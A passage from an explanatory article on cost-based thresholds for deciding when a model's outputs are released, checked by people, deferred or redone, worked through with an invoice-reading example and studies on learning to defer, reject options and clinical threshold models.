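| Unusual layout only | 2 | 41 | 43 |
| Both | 4 | 40 | 44 |

The company should send the reviewer only the second invoice, although the model is four times as likely to be wrong about the first. Sending only the first is worse than sending neither. The company still shouldn't trust the model's reading of the faded invoice, because asking the supplier to confirm the amount would cost 5, compared with an expected loss of 40.

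If h is the same for every case, the difference rule is the earlier rule for a constant residual error, and a threshold on p is enough. It can also be enough when cases that are hard for the model are also hard for people. Suppose clerks are half as likely to be wrong as the model, so that h = p/2. The rule becomes p > 2c/L, which raises the threshold for the invoices from 0.02 to 0.04 but keeps them in the same order. The objection to ranking by p applies only when people do well on some cases and badly on others with a similar p.

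Even then, the cost of ignoring h depends on whether reviewers have time to spare. Suppose that half of the 400 invoices with p = 0.40 have faded like the one above, and that clerks misread 1% of the other invoices they check. If the company inspects every invoice with p above 0.02, the 200 checks on faded invoices cost 2 each and save only 1 each, so it loses 200 a day. But if it can make only 500 checks a day, those 200 replace checks on invoices with p = 0.10, which would have saved 9 each instead of 1, so it loses 1,600 a day.

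Sending a case to a person by mistake is more expensive when the person is worse than the model. If p is 0.05 and h is 0.15, sending the case adds 12 to its expected cost: 2 for the person's time and 10 for the higher chance of error.

An organisation may also consider an error by an algorithm worse than the same error by a person. Raghu and colleagues allow for this with a factor λ, which turns the rule into (λp − h)L > c. Even a large λ has little effect where p is almost zero, so it need not rule out automation. When they ranked the eye photographs by predicted difference, they found that the algorithm made no errors on a group making up 44% of the total. This error-free group was 35% of the total when they ranked by the algorithm's uncertainty alone.

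The meaning of h depends on how the person works with the model. Punzi and colleagues distinguish systems in which a person verifies the model's output from those in which either the model or the person decides each case alone. In the first kind, h is the error that remains after inspection, while in the second, which is deferral proper, h is the person's error when working without the model. The inequality is the same for both, but a company shouldn't estimate h from clerks who read invoices unaided if its clerks will see the model's reading first.

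### Learning to defer

A company can estimate p and h separately and subtract one from the other. Learning to defer, a framework that Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed in 2018, trains the model with the person's decisions in view. The system has a classifier, which gives an answer, and a rejector, which chooses between the classifier and the person. Training tries to minimise their joint loss:

P(the model decides and is wrong) + P(the person decides and is wrong)

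*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows that the best possible system defers when the person is at least as likely to be right as the model (p ≥ h), and otherwise gives the most probable answer. This is the difference rule with the cost of human time set to zero. If every deferral instead has the same fixed cost, whatever the person decides, the problem reduces to Chow's reject option.

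The joint loss is hard to minimise directly because it counts errors. A small change to the model usually leaves the count unchanged, so training methods that follow a slope have nothing to follow. Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a smooth loss. They add "defer" to the K possible answers and have the model divide a total of 1 among the K + 1 options. The loss on each training case is

−log(share of the right answer) − log(share of "defer")

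where the second term applies only if the person got that case right.

Minimising this loss over all possible functions provably yields the best possible rule. On average, the loss weights each answer by its probability and "defer" by 1 − h, the probability that the person is right. The loss is lowest when the shares are proportional to these weights. For example, if three answers have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the person is right with probability 0.8, the answers' shares are 0.33, 0.17 and 0.06, and "defer" gets the largest share, 0.44. The system therefore defers, which is correct because the person's probability of error, h, is 0.2 and the model's, p, is 0.4.

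The main reason for joint training, as with an integrated rejector, is that real models can't represent every possible function. Here, joint training lets a simple model sacrifice accuracy on the cases that people handle well. Mozannar and Sontag ran 200 simulations of this, with two groups of cases and a person who was good at one of them. Joint training beat a comparison of separately trained estimates by 6.4 percentage points on average, but only with a version of the loss that ignored the right answer on cases the person got right. With the standard loss, the two methods performed about equally well.

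Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) later proved in *Who Should Predict?* that this kind of training can be computationally hard even when the classifier and the rejector are both linear, meaning that each divides the cases with a single flat boundary. Even if some such pair makes no errors, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair that does noticeably better than a coin toss, unless NP = RP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Without deferral, standard methods efficiently find a perfect linear classifier whenever one exists.

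The proof uses a person who always answers "no". The system then answers "yes" only where the rejector keeps the case and the classifier says "yes". Finding a good classifier and rejector therefore means finding two regions whose overlap contains exactly the positive cases, which computer scientists already knew was hard.

The theorem concerns the worst case, but Mozannar and colleagues offer two practical methods. One searches for the best linear pair exactly but works only for moderately sized problems. The other is a new training loss that is easier to use, though training isn't guaranteed to minimize it. On 1,000 artificial cases where the lowest possible error was about 7.5%, the exact search had an error of 11.2%, compared with 17.8% for the new loss and 21.4% for the best earlier method.

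Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* that joint training makes the classifier worst on the cases it was expected to defer. If staff are ill or on holiday, the classifier has to decide those cases itself. They therefore train the classifier and the estimates of human error separately.

### Several reviewers with limited time

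With several reviewers and no limits on their time, each case should go to whoever is most likely to be right, whether that is the model or a particular person. This can send every case to the best reviewer, who can't handle them all. Once each person has a limit, assigning cases one at a time can go badly wrong:

| | Clerk A is wrong | Clerk B is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice 1 | 1% | 2% |
| Invoice 2 | 5% | 40% |

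Suppose each clerk has time for one invoice. If the company gives invoice 1 to clerk A, who reads it best, clerk B gets invoice 2 and the expected loss is 41. Swapping the two reduces it to 7. Alves and colleagues therefore assign a whole batch, such as a day's cases, at once. A solver looks for the assignment that gives the most expected correct decisions without exceeding anyone's limit. The company sets these limits when it assigns the cases, so an absence doesn't require retraining.

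In tests on bank account applications, some of them fraudulent, with teams of nine simulated analysts, the system cut the cost of wrong decisions by an average of 8.4% compared with the alternatives. The simulated analysts' errors depended on the details of each application, which gave the system a pattern to learn. Real analysts may be less predictable. The model and each analyst also had to take about a tenth of the cases, so the result is better evidence about dividing work among people than about choosing between people and a model.

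When unfinished cases wait in a queue, each new one also adds to the delay. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) study this problem for language models in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, assuming that the experts are always right. Since h is then zero, the best rule is a threshold on the model's accuracy that changes with the length of the queue.

For example, suppose each waiting invoice costs 0.10 an hour and there is a 50% chance in any hour that the clerks finish one. If nine are waiting when a tenth arrives, and no more follow, the tenth will wait 20 hours on average. This adds 2 to the cost of checking it and raises the threshold on p from 0.02 to 0.04. The full calculation by Saketos and colleagues also includes the delay that a new case causes for later ones.

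### The human decisions that deferral requires

To estimate h, a company needs cases with both a person's decision and the right answer. Ordinary review records contain only the decision, so the right answer must come from another source, such as the panel that settled the grades of the eye photographs.

The amount of data needed depends on how much the error rates differ. A few dozen invoices of each kind would show a gap as large as clerks misreading 39% of faded invoices and 1% of the others. But estimating an error rate of around 5% to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 decisions with known answers per clerk for each kind of case.

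Many methods for several reviewers need every reviewer's decision on every training case. Alves and colleagues need only one decision per case, because they train a single model of the whole team that takes the reviewer's identity as an input. Mozannar and Sontag had human labels for only 5,000 of 55,000 small photographs, so they trained a model to predict human errors and used its predictions for the other 50,000. The combined system was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 95.2% for the simulated annotator alone and 95.1% for a system that compared separately trained estimates.

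The company also has to update its estimates when people leave, join or improve with practice. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, note that existing methods need costly retraining when the team changes. Their alternative uses conformal prediction to find the plausible answers for a case, then picks the expert best at telling them apart. If a digit could be a 3 or an 8, the case goes to whoever confuses those two least. This cut the labels needed per expert by up to 91.3% without reducing accuracy when data were scarce.

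A new model changes p for every case, and also changes h if reviewers see the model's output. The cases can change too. *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* (Pearson, 2024) gives the example of fraudsters who adapt to whatever the system detects. One of Pearson's remedies is to send unfamiliar cases straight to people and compare the model with the experts only on familiar ones.

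Applying the deferral rule can make even a good estimate of h wrong, because the rule determines the mix of cases people receive. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Much of the Same* that people's accuracy depends on that mix.

Data from daily operation are also incomplete. In the setting Saketos and colleagues study, the system receives the right answer only for cases it sends to an expert. If it overestimates the model's accuracy at some confidence level, it stops sending those cases and never gets the answers that would correct the estimate. Their algorithm therefore uses a cautious, low estimate of accuracy until it has enough answers, which leads to extra reviews early on.

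### Comparisons with a simple confidence threshold

Taking the reviewer into account is worth the effort only if it works better than a simple threshold on the model's confidence. Mozannar and colleagues compared such a threshold with six methods that take the person into account. The table shows the combined accuracy of the model and person. The first three rows use a simulated person, and the others use decisions made by real people.

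| Task | Simple threshold | Best of the six other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, perfect division possible | 88.2% | 99.2% |
| Artificial data, no perfect division | 79.7% | 87.9% |
| Small photographs, person perfect on half the categories | 74.7% | 79.5% |
| Small photographs, real annotators | 96.6% | 96.9% |
| Predicting reoffending | 67.8% | 68.2% |
| Hate speech | 92.6% | 92.4% |
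| Distorted photographs, level 1 (mildest) | 91.0% | 91.2% |
| Distorted photographs, level 2 | 87.5% | 87.2% |
| Distorted photographs, level 3 | 80.9% | 80.2% |
| Distorted photographs, level 4 | 75.6% | 75.5% |
| Collapsed lung on chest X-rays | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Airspace opacity on chest X-rays | 89.9% | 91.3% |

With simulated people, the best other method beat the simple threshold by 5 to 11 percentage points. With real people, the simple threshold came first in four of nine tasks and was never more than 1.4 points behind. The last column favours the other methods, because it takes the best of six for each task. Many of the gaps are too small to mean much. Each test on distorted photographs used about 240, so a gap of 0.3 points is less than one photograph.

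A likely explanation is that the simulated people had large blind spots that were easy to learn, while real people's errors were more evenly spread or harder to predict. Mozannar and colleagues recommend first trying a direct comparison of the model's confidence with the estimated human error, but in their results this did slightly worse than the simple threshold in six of the nine real tasks.

Mozannar and Sontag tested the effect of uneven errors more directly, using simulated radiologists. When the radiologist had a 70% chance of being right on every X-ray, estimating human error did no better than a threshold on the model's confidence, as expected from the algebra. When the radiologist did better on X-rays that showed medical devices, estimating human error helped, and joint training helped more.

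Raghu and colleagues' results also varied between datasets. On a second set of eye photographs, the algorithm's uncertainty was about as good as the predicted difference at finding photographs that the algorithm got right. The labels in this set were noisier because the right answer for each photograph had to be based on half of its individual grades.

A confidence threshold can also fail if the second decision-maker is weaker than the first. *System Switch* (2026) tests this with two AI models in place of a model and a person. A fast model passed its least confident decisions in a game to a slower one that reasoned at length. For one fast model trained on the game, no rate of deferral raised accuracy above what the model achieved alone. Deferring its least confident decisions still worked better than deferring random ones, so its confidence did identify its weaker decisions, but the slower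 model wasn't good enough at those decisions to help.

A company that already uses a threshold can check for both problems before it pays for a more complex system. It can take a few hundred of the cases it sends to reviewers, determine the right answers, and compare the reviewers' errors with the model's for each kind of case. If the reviewers are clearly better on every kind, and by a similar margin at each level of p, estimating h for every case will gain little. If they are no better than the model on some recognisable kind of case, such as faded invoices, the company can stop sending those and keep the threshold for the rest.

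## When inspection, rejection and release each cost least

The inspection rule and Chow's rule both use a threshold on p, the probability that an output is wrong. They may select the same outputs or different ones, depending on what happens to an output after the model withholds it.

### When the two rules agree

The inspection threshold is c/L, the cost of a check divided by the loss from an uncaught error. Chow's threshold is d, the cost of withholding an output divided by the same loss. If every withheld output goes to a reviewer and the review costs c in total, then d = c/L and the two rules are the same. For the invoices, both rules select the 2,000 readings with p above 0.02, and the company pays 12,000 a day under either one.

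The rules still agree when reviewers make mistakes, as long as every inspected output has the same probability r of being wrong after review. A review then costs c + rL, so d becomes c/L + r, the threshold Lonkar derived for inspection.

They can stop matching when the withheld output goes somewhere else. If clerks re-enter withheld invoices from scratch, d is 0.2, and the model withholds 500 readings a day instead of 2,000.

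A fixed d can also mislead when the cost of a review depends on what the reviewer finds. So far repairs have been treated as free, but a clerk who finds a wrong amount has to enter the right one. If that costs as much as re-entering the invoice (D = 20), an inspection costs c + pD on average, which is 2.20 for an invoice with p = 0.01 and 10 for one with p = 0.40.

Suppose the company estimates d from its accounts. Inspecting the 2,000 most doubtful invoices turns up 405 errors on average, so checks and repairs together cost 12,100, or 6.05 per invoice. Dividing 6.05 by L gives a d of about 0.06, which would lead the company to release an invoice with p = 0.04. But it should inspect that invoice, because releasing it costs 4 on average and inspecting it costs only 2.80. The average inspection cost is too high for this invoice because most of the repair bill comes from more doubtful ones.

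### Release, inspect or discard

The company can also discard a reading unseen and have a clerk enter the invoice afresh. Assume that reviewers find every error and that re-entry always gives the right amount. The three actions then have these expected costs:

| Action | Expected cost | p = 0.01 | p = 0.10 | p = 0.40 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | pL | 1 | 10 | 40 | 95 |
| Inspect | c + pD | 2.20 | 4 | 10 | 21 |
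| Discard | D | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Inspecting is cheaper than releasing when c + pD < pL, which means p > c/(L − D). It is cheaper than discarding when c + pD < D, which means p < 1 − c/D. The company should therefore inspect when

c/(L − D) < p < 1 − c/D

For the invoices, the limits are 2/80 = 0.025 and 1 − 2/20 = 0.90. The company releases the 8,000 safest readings, inspects the next 1,900 and discards the last 100, at a total daily cost of 8,000 + 6,000 + 4,000 + 2,000 = 20,000. The earlier total of 12,000 was lower only because it left out the cost of repairs.

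Inspection is worthwhile only up to a certain value of p, because checking an output that is almost certainly wrong usually just adds a step before the redo. Checking the 100 readings with p = 0.95 would identify about five that are right and save five re-entries, worth 100 in total, but the checks would cost 200.

Without inspection, the company would use Chow's rule with d = D/L = 0.20 and pay 33,000 a day. If it could inspect readings but not discard them unseen, it would inspect all 2,000 doubtful readings and pay 20,100 a day. The option to inspect therefore saves 13,000 a day here, while the option to discard unseen saves only 100, because few readings have a p above 0.90.

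Discarding also changes which invoices the company should check when it can't check them all. A check saves the cost of releasing or discarding the reading, whichever is cheaper, minus the cost of the check, c + pD. That saving is 6 for an invoice with p = 0.10, 10 for one with p = 0.40, and −1 for one with p = 0.95. If the clerks can make only 500 checks a day, they should send the 100 readings with p = 0.95 straight to re-entry, then check the 400 with p = 0.40 and 100 of those with p = 0.10. This costs 28,400 a day, compared with 29,100 for checking the 500 readings with the highest p.

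### When checking stops paying

A check saves the most at p = D/L, where releasing and discarding cost the same. For the invoices this is p = 0.20, and both actions cost 20. A check at that point finds a correct reading 80% of the time and each time saves a re-entry worth 20, so it is worth 16 on average. Since a check is worth less at any other p, no reading is worth inspecting once c reaches

D(1 − D/L) = 20 × 0.8 = 16

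The two limits meet at 0.20 when c = 16, because 16/80 = 1 − 16/20 = 0.20. If a check costs more than 16, the company should choose between releasing and discarding.

When D is small compared with L, D(1 − D/L) is only slightly less than D, so checking is no longer worthwhile when it costs nearly as much as redoing the work. A clerk can check one amount against an invoice much faster than they can type in the whole invoice. But someone checking that a summary of a long report omits nothing important must read the report, which is most of the work of writing a summary.

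An expensive redo can also make checking pointless. If D were 90, finding an error would save only 10, because the company would pay 90 to fix a mistake that costs 100. The limit on c would then be 9. This limit, D(1 − D/L), is largest when D is half of L, so under these assumptions a check is never worth more than L/4, a quarter of the loss from an error.

The cost of a check, c, includes the cost of waiting for it. Suppose that re-entry is immediate but reviewers have a backlog, and that the wait costs 3 per invoice. Then c rises from 2 to 5, and the range for inspection narrows to between 0.0625 and 0.75. The company still treats every group of invoices as before. If the wait costs 11, the range is 0.1625 to 0.35, and no invoices fall within it. The company then does best to inspect none of the invoices, release 9,500 readings and re-enter 500.

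Redoing the work may not need a person. Suppose a second model can read a discarded invoice for 0.50, and 5% of its readings are wrong regardless of the first model's errors. Including the cost of those errors, a redo then costs 0.50 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.50. The range for inspection becomes 0.021 to 0.64. The upper limit drops because rejecting an invoice and redoing it without checking is now much cheaper. If the second model tended to repeat the first one's mistakes, its error rate on the discarded invoices would be higher and the redo would be worth less.

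### Testing and treatment in medicine

A doctor whose patient may have a disease faces the same three choices. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the "testing" threshold, treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold, and otherwise run the test and treat according to the result. For model outputs, an error corresponds to the disease, inspection to the test, and redoing the output to the treatment.

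With no test available, there is a single threshold, which Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give as

1/(1 + B/H)

B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. Re-entering a wrong reading saves L − D = 80, which corresponds to B, and re-entering a right one wastes D = 20, which corresponds to H. The threshold is therefore 1/(1 + B/H) = 1/(1 + 4) = 0.20, the same as D/L. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that a test divides this single threshold into two.

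Real tests make mistakes. Let Se be the test's sensitivity, the share of sick patients it identifies, and Sp its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, compare testing first with treating nobody. Testing gains B for each sick patient it identifies, loses H for each healthy patient it wrongly flags, and costs c per patient, including any harm from the test itself. The gains and losses balance at the testing threshold:

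(c + (1 − Sp)H)/(Se × B + (1 − Sp)H)

The other comparison is with treating everybody. Testing now gains H for each healthy patient it clears and loses B for each sick patient it misses, which gives the test-treatment threshold:

(Sp × H − c)/(Sp × H + (1 − Se)B)

With a perfect test, Se and Sp are both 1, and the formulas reduce to c/B and 1 − c/H. For the invoices these are 0.025 and 0.90, as before.

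If clerks catch 90% of wrong readings and mistake 2% of the right ones for errors, the thresholds become 0.033 and 0.64. If they catch only half of the wrong readings, the thresholds become 0.059 and 0.30. The company should then re-enter the 400 invoices with p = 0.40 without inspecting them, because inspecting one would cost about 26 on average, mostly from errors that the clerk misses. Less reliable reviewers narrow the range in which inspection costs least from both ends, and the upper limit moves much further.

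Doctors haven't used the threshold model widely. Djulbegovic and colleagues attribute this to thresholds that seemed implausibly far from those doctors act on, and suggest that misuse of the model is partly responsible. For some conditions, such as a recurrent blood clot, the disease is the same event that the treatment should prevent. If the estimate of harm already includes the probability of that event, multiplying the two counts the probability twice.

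A company can make the same mistake with L, which must be the average loss per wrong invoice released. Released invoices cost the company 48,500 a day, or 4.85 each on average, but that average already includes the probability of an error. If a manager entered 4.85 as L, the simple threshold c/L would be 0.41 instead of 0.02, and the clerks would check only 100 invoices.

A cheap test can also be used to choose which cases get an expensive one. Böttcher and Felder analyse sequences in which the second test is done only if the first is positive. This saves money when the first test is cheap and seldom positive. Suppose software checks each reading against the company's purchase orders, at a cost of 0.10 per reading, and sends 95% of the wrong readings and 10% of the right ones to a clerk. For an invoice with p = 0.10, the sequence costs 2.87 on average, compared with 4 for a clerk alone. For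 one with p = 0.01, it costs 0.56, compared with 1 for releasing the reading unchecked.

The 8,000 safest invoices are worth checking only with the software. It doesn't help with the 400 invoices at p = 0.40, because the errors it misses cost more than the clerk's time it saves. Using the software for the two safest groups, a clerk for the third and re-entry for the fourth cuts the daily cost from 20,000 to about 14,800.

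### Three-way decisions

Researchers studying rough sets arrived at the same calculation. A rough set describes a category whose exact membership can't be determined from the available data. *Handbook of Rough Set Extensions and Uncertainty Models* (2026) describes a version that uses expected losses to divide cases into a positive, a negative and a boundary region. In Yiyu Yao's three-way decision model, these regions correspond to accepting a case, rejecting it and deferring the decision.

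The model needs a loss for each combination of action and truth. For the invoices, these are:

| | Reading is right | Reading is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 100 |
| Inspect | 2 | 22 |
| Discard | 20 | 20 |

*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) gives Yao's two thresholds, which apply to the probability that the reading is right. Releasing a wrong reading costs 78 more than inspecting it, and inspecting a right one costs 2 more than releasing it, so the company should release when that probability is above 78/(78 + 2) = 0.975. Inspecting a wrong reading costs 2 more than discarding it, and discarding a right one costs 18 more than inspecting it, so the company should discard when the probability is below 2/(2 + 18) = 0.10. In terms of p, the limits are again 0.025 and 0.90. Writing out the table lets the company change any of its six entries, for example if a clerk can correct a wrong reading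 for less than the cost of full re-entry.

Derner applies the theory to robots that take instructions through a language model. A robot can execute an instruction, refuse it or take the middle action of asking the person who gave it. Executing an unsafe instruction has a loss of 20, refusing a clear one 4, asking about a clear one 1 and asking about an unsafe one 2. If the instruction must be either clear or unsafe, the robot should execute it when the probability that it is clear exceeds 18/19, or about 0.95, refuse it when that probability is below 0.40, and ask about it in between. If the instruction must be either clear or ambiguous, the robot should never refuse, because asking always has a lower expected loss than refusing.

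In tests on household instructions, this method had an average loss of 0.28 per instruction. The alternatives, which included telling the model the costs in its prompt, had average losses of 0.57 to 0.83. The method executed none of the 142 unsafe test instructions. In new settings, its losses were significantly lower in only about half of the comparisons, though significantly higher in none. Three small models made these decisions about written instructions, so the tests evaluate the decision rule rather than a working robot. Each decision took eleven model responses instead of one.

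The tests also showed a problem with coarse confidence scores. One version based its confidence only on a vote among ten sampled answers, which were often unanimous. Every unanimous vote for "clear" gets the same probability, and if that probability is below the threshold for acting, the robot never acts. With two of the six model configurations, this version never executed a clear instruction.

### High scores and middle scores

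A detector of bad outputs usually sends the outputs with the highest scores to people, whereas a model with a reject option sends those with scores in the middle. These practices are consistent because the two scores measure different things. A detector's score is p, the probability that the output is bad, while a classifier's score is s, the probability of the positive class, and its label is most doubtful when s is in the middle of its range.

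Cui, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning*, derive the middle range for a model that estimates the probability s that a patient has heart disease. An automatic negative diagnosis costs s × C_FN on average, where C_FN is the cost of missing the disease. An automatic positive diagnosis costs (1 − s) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false alarm. A manual review costs C_man and, by assumption, is always right. Review is therefore the cheapest option when

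C_man/C_FN < s < 1 − C_man/C_FP

If a review costs 1, a false alarm 5 and a missed case 20, review costs least on average for patients with s between 0.05 and 0.80. The range extends closer to 0 than to 1 because a missed case costs more than a false alarm.

Review can therefore be worthwhile for one patient but not for another with the same error probability. The more likely label is "healthy" at s = 0.10 and "diseased" at s = 0.90, and each has a 0.10 probability of being wrong. The expected cost is 2 for the "healthy" label and 0.50 for the "diseased" label, so only the first patient's case is worth reviewing. A single threshold on p would send both cases to review or neither, as would a review range centred on s = 0.5, like the one that maximised accuracy in Muric and Minton's analysis.

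The range disappears once a review costs C_FP × C_FN/(C_FP + C_FN) or more, which is 4 in this example. The model then gives a positive diagnosis above a single threshold of C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN), or 0.20. This is Elkan's rule for choosing between two labels without a reviewer.

Cui and colleagues also simulated the workflow with data on 918 patients, choosing the thresholds that gave the lowest cost on a validation sample. A review always cost 1, and a miss cost 2 to 10 times as much as a false alarm. When a false alarm cost 4, the selected policies sent 28% to 43% of cases to review, depending on the model and the cost of a miss. When it cost 12, they sent 60% to 71%. Cost-based thresholds can therefore send a large share of cases to review when the model is uncertain about many patients and errors are costly.

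The range for invoices follows from the same formula if "positive" means that the reading is wrong. Subtracting pD from the cost of each action doesn't change which action costs least. The remaining costs are p(L − D) for releasing, c for inspecting and (1 − p)D for discarding. In the formula, a missed error therefore costs L − D = 80, a false alarm costs D = 20 and a review costs c = 2.

So a detector of bad outputs can also have a middle range that a person inspects, as long as the system can act on the highest-scoring outputs without a person. The company inspects only invoices with p between 0.025 and 0.90 because it can re-enter those above 0.90 without inspecting them. If it couldn't, it would inspect everything above 0.025. Likewise, if a hospital required a doctor to confirm every positive diagnosis, the doctors in the example would review every patient with s above 0.05, including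 those above 0.80.

Confusing an error detector's score with a class score can be expensive. Someone used to class scores might mistake an error detector's 0.95 for high confidence and release the reading. If this happened to all 100 invoices with p = 0.95, the expected loss would be 9,500, whereas re-entering them would cost 2,000.

### "Cannot determine" as an answer

A model's answer that it cannot determine something can be a correct finding, even though it resembles withholding an answer. In the audits of patient records by Chatrath and colleagues, it was the right answer in a fifth of the 750 cases, because 123 lacked the data to settle the question and 27 were medically ambiguous. One kind of audit asks whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. If the record has no kidney measurements from after the scan, "lack of data" is the correct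 finding, and sending the case to a clinician won't supply the missing measurements.

Such a verdict has its own probability of being wrong, like a "yes" or a "no", and the same rule can determine whether to check it. With the invoices, "no amount stated" may be right or wrong, but a field left blank because the model can't tell a 3 from an 8 contains no answer to check.

Chatrath and colleagues tested a policy that ignores this distinction and sends every indeterminate verdict to a clinician. Averaged over 16 systems and 31 accuracy targets, it sent 48.9% of audits to review, compared with 53.0% for a threshold on confidence alone, although they had expected it to waste reviewers' time. Indeterminate verdicts were right 49.3% of the time and definite ones 75.7%, so an indeterminate verdict was useful evidence of an error.

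Their remaining objection is that such a policy can never release an indeterminate verdict, however reliable that verdict is, so it sets a minimum amount of review. The policy would also stay the same if later models became much better at these verdicts. Within each kind of verdict, the systems' stated confidence still helped to separate right answers from wrong ones, and Chatrath and colleagues accept that using both signals would work better than using either alone. A cost-based rule can use both by including the kind of verdict in the estimate of p. It would still send many indeterminate verdicts to a clinician, but because they were likely to be wrong rather than because they were indeterminate.

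### Conditions that change the cheapest action

The table below applies the formulas to the invoices, with L fixed at 100. When nobody can redo a discarded output, the cost of going without it replaces D. In the rows with a blank field, that cost is 30.

| Reviewer available? | Cost of delay per check | Cost of redoing or going without | Is checking cheaper than remaking? | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
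| Yes | None | Re-entry costs 20 | Yes, a check costs 2 | Release up to p = 0.025, inspect up to 0.90, discard above |
| Yes | 3 | Re-entry costs 20 | Yes, a check costs 5 with the delay | Release up to 0.0625, inspect up to 0.75, discard above |
| Yes | None | Re-entry costs 20 | Barely or not at all, a check costs 16 or more | Release up to 0.20, discard above |
| No | None | Re-entry costs 20 | No check is possible | Release up to 0.20, discard above |
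| Yes | None | A second model costs 5.50, counting its errors | Yes, a check costs 2 | Release up to 0.021, inspect up to 0.64, discard above |
| Yes | None | A blank field costs 30 | Nobody can remake it, a check costs 2 | Release up to 0.029, inspect up to 0.93, withhold above |
| No | None | A blank field costs 30 | Neither is possible | Release up to 0.30, withhold above |
| Yes or no | Any | 100 or more | Makes no difference | Release everything |

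## Whether the model's probabilities are accurate enough for a cost-based threshold

Every threshold so far is a number to compare with p, the estimated probability that an output is wrong. The estimate only has to be accurate enough to put each output on the right side of the threshold. How accurate that is depends on where the threshold lies and how many outputs lie close to it.

### The effect of a biased p

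DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's first theorem gives the best threshold for calibrated probabilities, and they prove a second theorem about biased ones. Suppose a model overstates its probability of being right by a constant μ. If the best threshold is t*, the model escalates a case only when the true probability is below t* − μ. The expected cost rises as μ moves away from zero in either direction. The shift has the opposite sign for error probabilities, so a company whose model understates the error probability p by μ inspects an output only when the true p exceeds c/L + μ.

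In the simplest version of the invoice example, repairs are free and the company either inspects a reading or releases it. The threshold is 0.02, and with accurate probabilities the daily cost is 12,000. If the model's p is too low by 0.09, the effective threshold on the true p is 0.11. The 1,500 invoices with a true p of 0.10 then get an estimated p of 0.01, so the company releases them and the daily cost doubles to 24,000.

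A much smaller error in the other direction costs almost as much. If the model overstates p by 0.02, it gives the 8,000 safest invoices a p of 0.03, and the clerks check all 10,000 invoices at a cost of 20,000. A smaller error is enough here because the safest group lies only 0.01 below the threshold, while the next group lies 0.08 above it.

A company that knows about a constant bias can correct it by moving the threshold. A rule that only ranks outputs needs no correction, because a constant bias doesn't change their order. But a bias can't be constant over the whole range of probabilities, because understating a probability of 0.01 by 0.09 would give a negative number. If the bias differs between kinds of cases, no single shift of the threshold corrects it.

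### Low thresholds and rare errors

With a threshold of 0.02, the model has to distinguish readings that are right 99% of the time from readings that are right 97% of the time. If p is off by two percentage points, the decision stays the same for an invoice with p = 0.40 but can change for one with p = 0.01. If an error cost only five times as much as a check, the threshold would be 0.20, and every p in the example could be off by almost 0.10 without changing a decision.

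Summary measures of calibration can hide errors in the lowest probabilities. A common one, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies over all outputs. Suppose that 3% of the 8,000 safest invoices are wrong, instead of the stated 1%, and the other groups are perfectly calibrated. The average gap is only 1.6 percentage points, but the company releases 8,000 invoices that it should inspect. It loses 24,000 a day on their errors, while inspecting them would cost 16,000.

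Some scores are too coarse for a low threshold. Bachar and colleagues asked language models how confident they were and rounded each answer to the nearest 5%. If the company used such a score alone, every threshold on p from 0 up to just below 0.05 would select the same outputs, so the company would have to treat an error that costs as much as 50 checks the same as one that costs as much as 1,000.

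### A separate threshold for each class

Chow proved that no other rule makes fewer errors at the same rejection rate, but his proof assumes exact probabilities. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto show how the rule can fail without them. In their example, the measurements of two classes overlap, and in the overlap the model overstates the probability of class 1 and understates that of class 2. It therefore answers "class 1" in some cases that it should reject, and rejects some cases where it should answer "class 2". Raising the threshold reduces the first kind of mistake but increases the second, and lowering it does the reverse.

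The company can fix this by giving each class its own threshold. Suppose the true error probability is twice the stated p when the company's fraud model labels an invoice "genuine", and half the stated p when it labels one "fraudulent". If c/L is 0.02, the company should inspect "genuine" labels with a stated p above 0.01 and "fraudulent" labels with a stated p above 0.04. An invoice with a stated p of 0.03 should therefore be inspected if it is labeled "genuine" (true p of 0.06) but not if it is labeled "fraudulent" (true p of 0.015).

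Fumera and colleagues search for the thresholds step by step, starting with values so low that the model rejects nothing. Each step raises the threshold that gains the most accuracy per additional rejection, and the search stops when another step would exceed the permitted rejection rate. They tested the method with two classifiers that sorted 10,944 pixels from images of farmland near Feltwell, England, into five types of land cover. For both classifiers, separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single one across rejection rates up to 20%.

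However, they chose the thresholds on the same 5,820 pixels that they used to measure accuracy. Five thresholds can fit the quirks of one sample more closely than a single threshold can, so some of the gain might disappear on new pixels. They prove that the best separate thresholds are at least as good as the best single one, which follows because five equal thresholds are the same as a single one. But a company has to estimate its thresholds from limited data, so its separate thresholds could still do worse. Setting a threshold for each class also corrects only errors that depend on the predicted class. If the model is overconfident about one supplier's invoices, the company needs a threshold for that supplier.

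### Language models that decide when to escalate

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the escalation thresholds of eight language models. The models had to predict outcomes in five domains: whether a guest would keep a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, which of two films a viewer would prefer, and whom a survey respondent would save in a dilemma involving a self-driving car. The main results leave out the dilemmas. Each prompt in the main experiment contained a fact about accuracy, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700.

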